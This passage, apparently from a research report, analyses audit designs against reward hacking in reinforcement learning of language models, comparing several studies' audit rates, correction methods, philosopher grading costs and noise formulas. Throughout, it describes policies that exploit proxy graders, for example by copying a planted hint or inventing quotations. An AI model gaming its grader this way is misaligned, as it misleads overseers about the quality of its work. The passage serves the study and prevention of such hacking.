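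The audit budgets are also hard to compare directly, because Wang and colleagues count audits as a share of all answers and Li and colleagues count them as a share of passes. As a share of all answers, the targeted checks in the coding task covered about 13%, and the checks on random groups covered 24% to 27%. The design that failed therefore checked a larger share of answers than the highest partial rate in the chat study.

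Finally, Li and colleagues counted hacks, while Wang and colleagues measured how often judges preferred the answers. A policy can write better answers on average and still exploit its grader, judging by the 11% of unsupported gain under 20% audits. The teams also used different targeting rules, and neither tried the other's. The finding that random audits match targeted ones therefore applies to targeting by disagreement between two proxies, and may not hold for a better rule.

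Li and colleagues also offer a way to predict whether a design will work. They had the starting policy answer about 1,000 problems and calculated whether the audits would, on average, push it towards hacks or away from them. The direction of this push correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 they had predicted in advance. This check takes little effort when a program does the labelling, but philosophers would need 875 hours to read the 5,250 passes in one such set from the arithmetic task.

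### Audits that reach only some of the errors

Every partial audit leaves some faulty outputs unread, and Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed when the ones it does read are enough. They first prove that training needs some information from outside the proxy grader. If the grader accepts two kinds of answer, one correct and one faulty, then swapping which kind is correct would leave the scores, the policy's training and the logs unchanged. No method that uses only those logs can be guaranteed to tell which kind is correct. A reader who knows that hypothetical consent isn't consent can tell, but that knowledge doesn't come from the scores.

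Moya and colleagues then designed a correction that keeps the proxy's reward and adds a push away from the faults that auditors find, after removing the part of that push that would slow the reward's growth. If the correction is strong enough, correct answers become more common and faulty ones rarer. Their main guarantee assumes that audits cover every accepted fault the policy produces. If audits cover only some of these faults, the correction still opposes faults overall if moving the policy away from the audited ones also moves it away from the unaudited ones.

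In the hospital case, penalizing invented quotations from Ross would probably also discourage invented quotations from Kant, since the policy can avoid both by quoting less. The same penalty might have no effect on faults involving hypothetical consent. The number of arguments the philosophers read therefore matters less than whether they see each kind of fault.

If developers select accepted answers for audit at random, and each answer has a known chance of selection, they can divide the weight of each detected fault by that chance. This corrects on average for the faults in answers that weren't audited, but the correction is noisy when audits are rare. At an audit rate of 25%, each detected fault counts four times, and at 2% it counts fifty times. The correction doesn't cover answers that a targeting rule never selects.

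Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a small language model that had to replace six digits with pairs of digits from a table. The proxy checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the policy could pass by copying it. Ordinary training raised the pass rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, but the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when the researchers audited every pass, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them. The smaller audit needed an average of 72 labels per run.

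This is encouraging, but the task had one obvious way to cheat, and the auditor never made mistakes. Faults remained common in a separate simulation where the auditors always checked the same small set of answers. Li and colleagues also tried the correction in their arithmetic task. The original version ruined the policy within one step, and under an adapted version hacks rose to 65% of answers. They tried the adapted version only once, so their changes may have caused the failure, but a quarter is not a safe audit rate for every task.

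### Putting philosophers in the loop

All these experiments used programs that could check an answer quickly. The table shows how long philosophers would need to do the same number of audits if each took ten minutes.

| Design | Audits per run | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2% | 6,144 | 1,024 |
| The same, 5% | 15,360 | 2,560 |
| The same, 20% | 61,440 | 10,240 |
| Li and colleagues, coding, fewest passes first | 1,314–1,385 | 219–231 |
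| The same, random groups | 2,451–2,714 | 409–452 |
| Moya and colleagues, a quarter of passes | 72 | 12 |

A 20% audit would take one person about five years and cost roughly a million dollars at $100 an hour. A 2% audit would take six months of full-time work, and in the experiment that rate hardly improved the answers. The hospital project's 150 hours would cover 900 arguments, or 0.3% of such a run. To keep the expected fine the same at that rate, $F$ would have to be about 340, almost seven times the value that already made the updates too noisy.

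Audits would also slow training. Wang and colleagues' full run took about eight hours, or less than a minute per step. At a 2% audit rate, about ten of the 512 answers in each step need an audit before the policy can update. Ten philosophers working at once would add ten minutes to every step, and all ten would have to work for 100 hours over the full run. At 20%, the same schedule would need about 100 philosophers.

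The smaller figures come from short runs in which cheating was already common. They suggest a plan that takes less of the philosophers' time. The philosophers would first identify a recurring fault in a held-out audit, then audit arguments during a few dozen training steps to remove it. At ten minutes per argument, the design used for coding would take about 220 hours. Nobody has tried this with moral arguments, and Li and colleagues did not test whether hacking returns after their 40 steps.

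Their rule would also need adapting, because a rubric gives graded scores. The developers could count an argument as a pass if it scores above, say, 0.7, and send the philosophers any argument that is the only one in its group of eight to pass. Checking these arguments makes sense because training will reinforce them most strongly. But they will also include some of the policy's most original good work, which philosophers may be more likely to flag by mistake.

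No experiment has measured what noisy expert grades would do to these updates, so the rest of this section is inference. Li and colleagues assume that their slower check is reliable, and they warn that any blind spots would draw the policy towards them. *Rate or Fate?*, a theoretical analysis of training with an unreliable yes-or-no grader, gives a first estimate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the average difference in push between good and bad outputs is

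$$\frac{s-f}{\sigma}$$

where $s$ is the grader's sensitivity, $f$ is its false-flag rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If half the arguments are defective, a perfect grader produces a difference of 2. Philosophers who catch 60% of defective arguments and flag 10% of sound ones produce a difference of 0.5/0.477, or 1.05. The policy would still learn in the right direction, but about half as strongly.

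That estimate assumes the philosophers grade everything and their grades are the whole reward. When they only correct the proxy's passes, the requirement is stricter. Suppose one defective argument passes in a group of eight and the other seven fail. If the philosophers miss the flaw, the push is +2.47, and if they catch it and apply the reversing penalty, the push is −2.47. The average is

$$2.47\,(1-2s)$$

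so the audit discourages the argument only if the philosophers catch more than half of such flaws. At 60% sensitivity, the average push is just −0.49. A larger fine would not help, since −2.47 is already the strongest push possible in a group of eight.

A second reader could help if a flag from either reader were enough. If their mistakes are independent, two philosophers would catch 84% of defective arguments and wrongly flag 19% of sound ones. The average push on the defective argument would then be −1.68, while a sound argument in its place would still get +1.53, down from +1.98 with one reader. Adding the second reader doubles the reading time, and accepting either reader's flag is the opposite of the advice for a held-out audit, where a second reader is most useful for rejecting weak flags.

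Numerical grades create a different problem under Wang and colleagues' formula. Suppose the proxy overrates an argument by exactly the tolerance, so the argument should not be fined, and a philosopher's grade has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. Half the time she grades too harshly, by 0.12 on average, and the argument is fined. The average fine in those cases is 0.6 with $F$ at 5 and 6 with $F$ at 50, on a scale where a perfect argument receives a reward of 1. When she grades too generously, the argument gets no bonus to offset these fines. A wider tolerance would reduce the mistaken fines, but it would also let the policy keep more of the reward it gains by exploiting the proxy.
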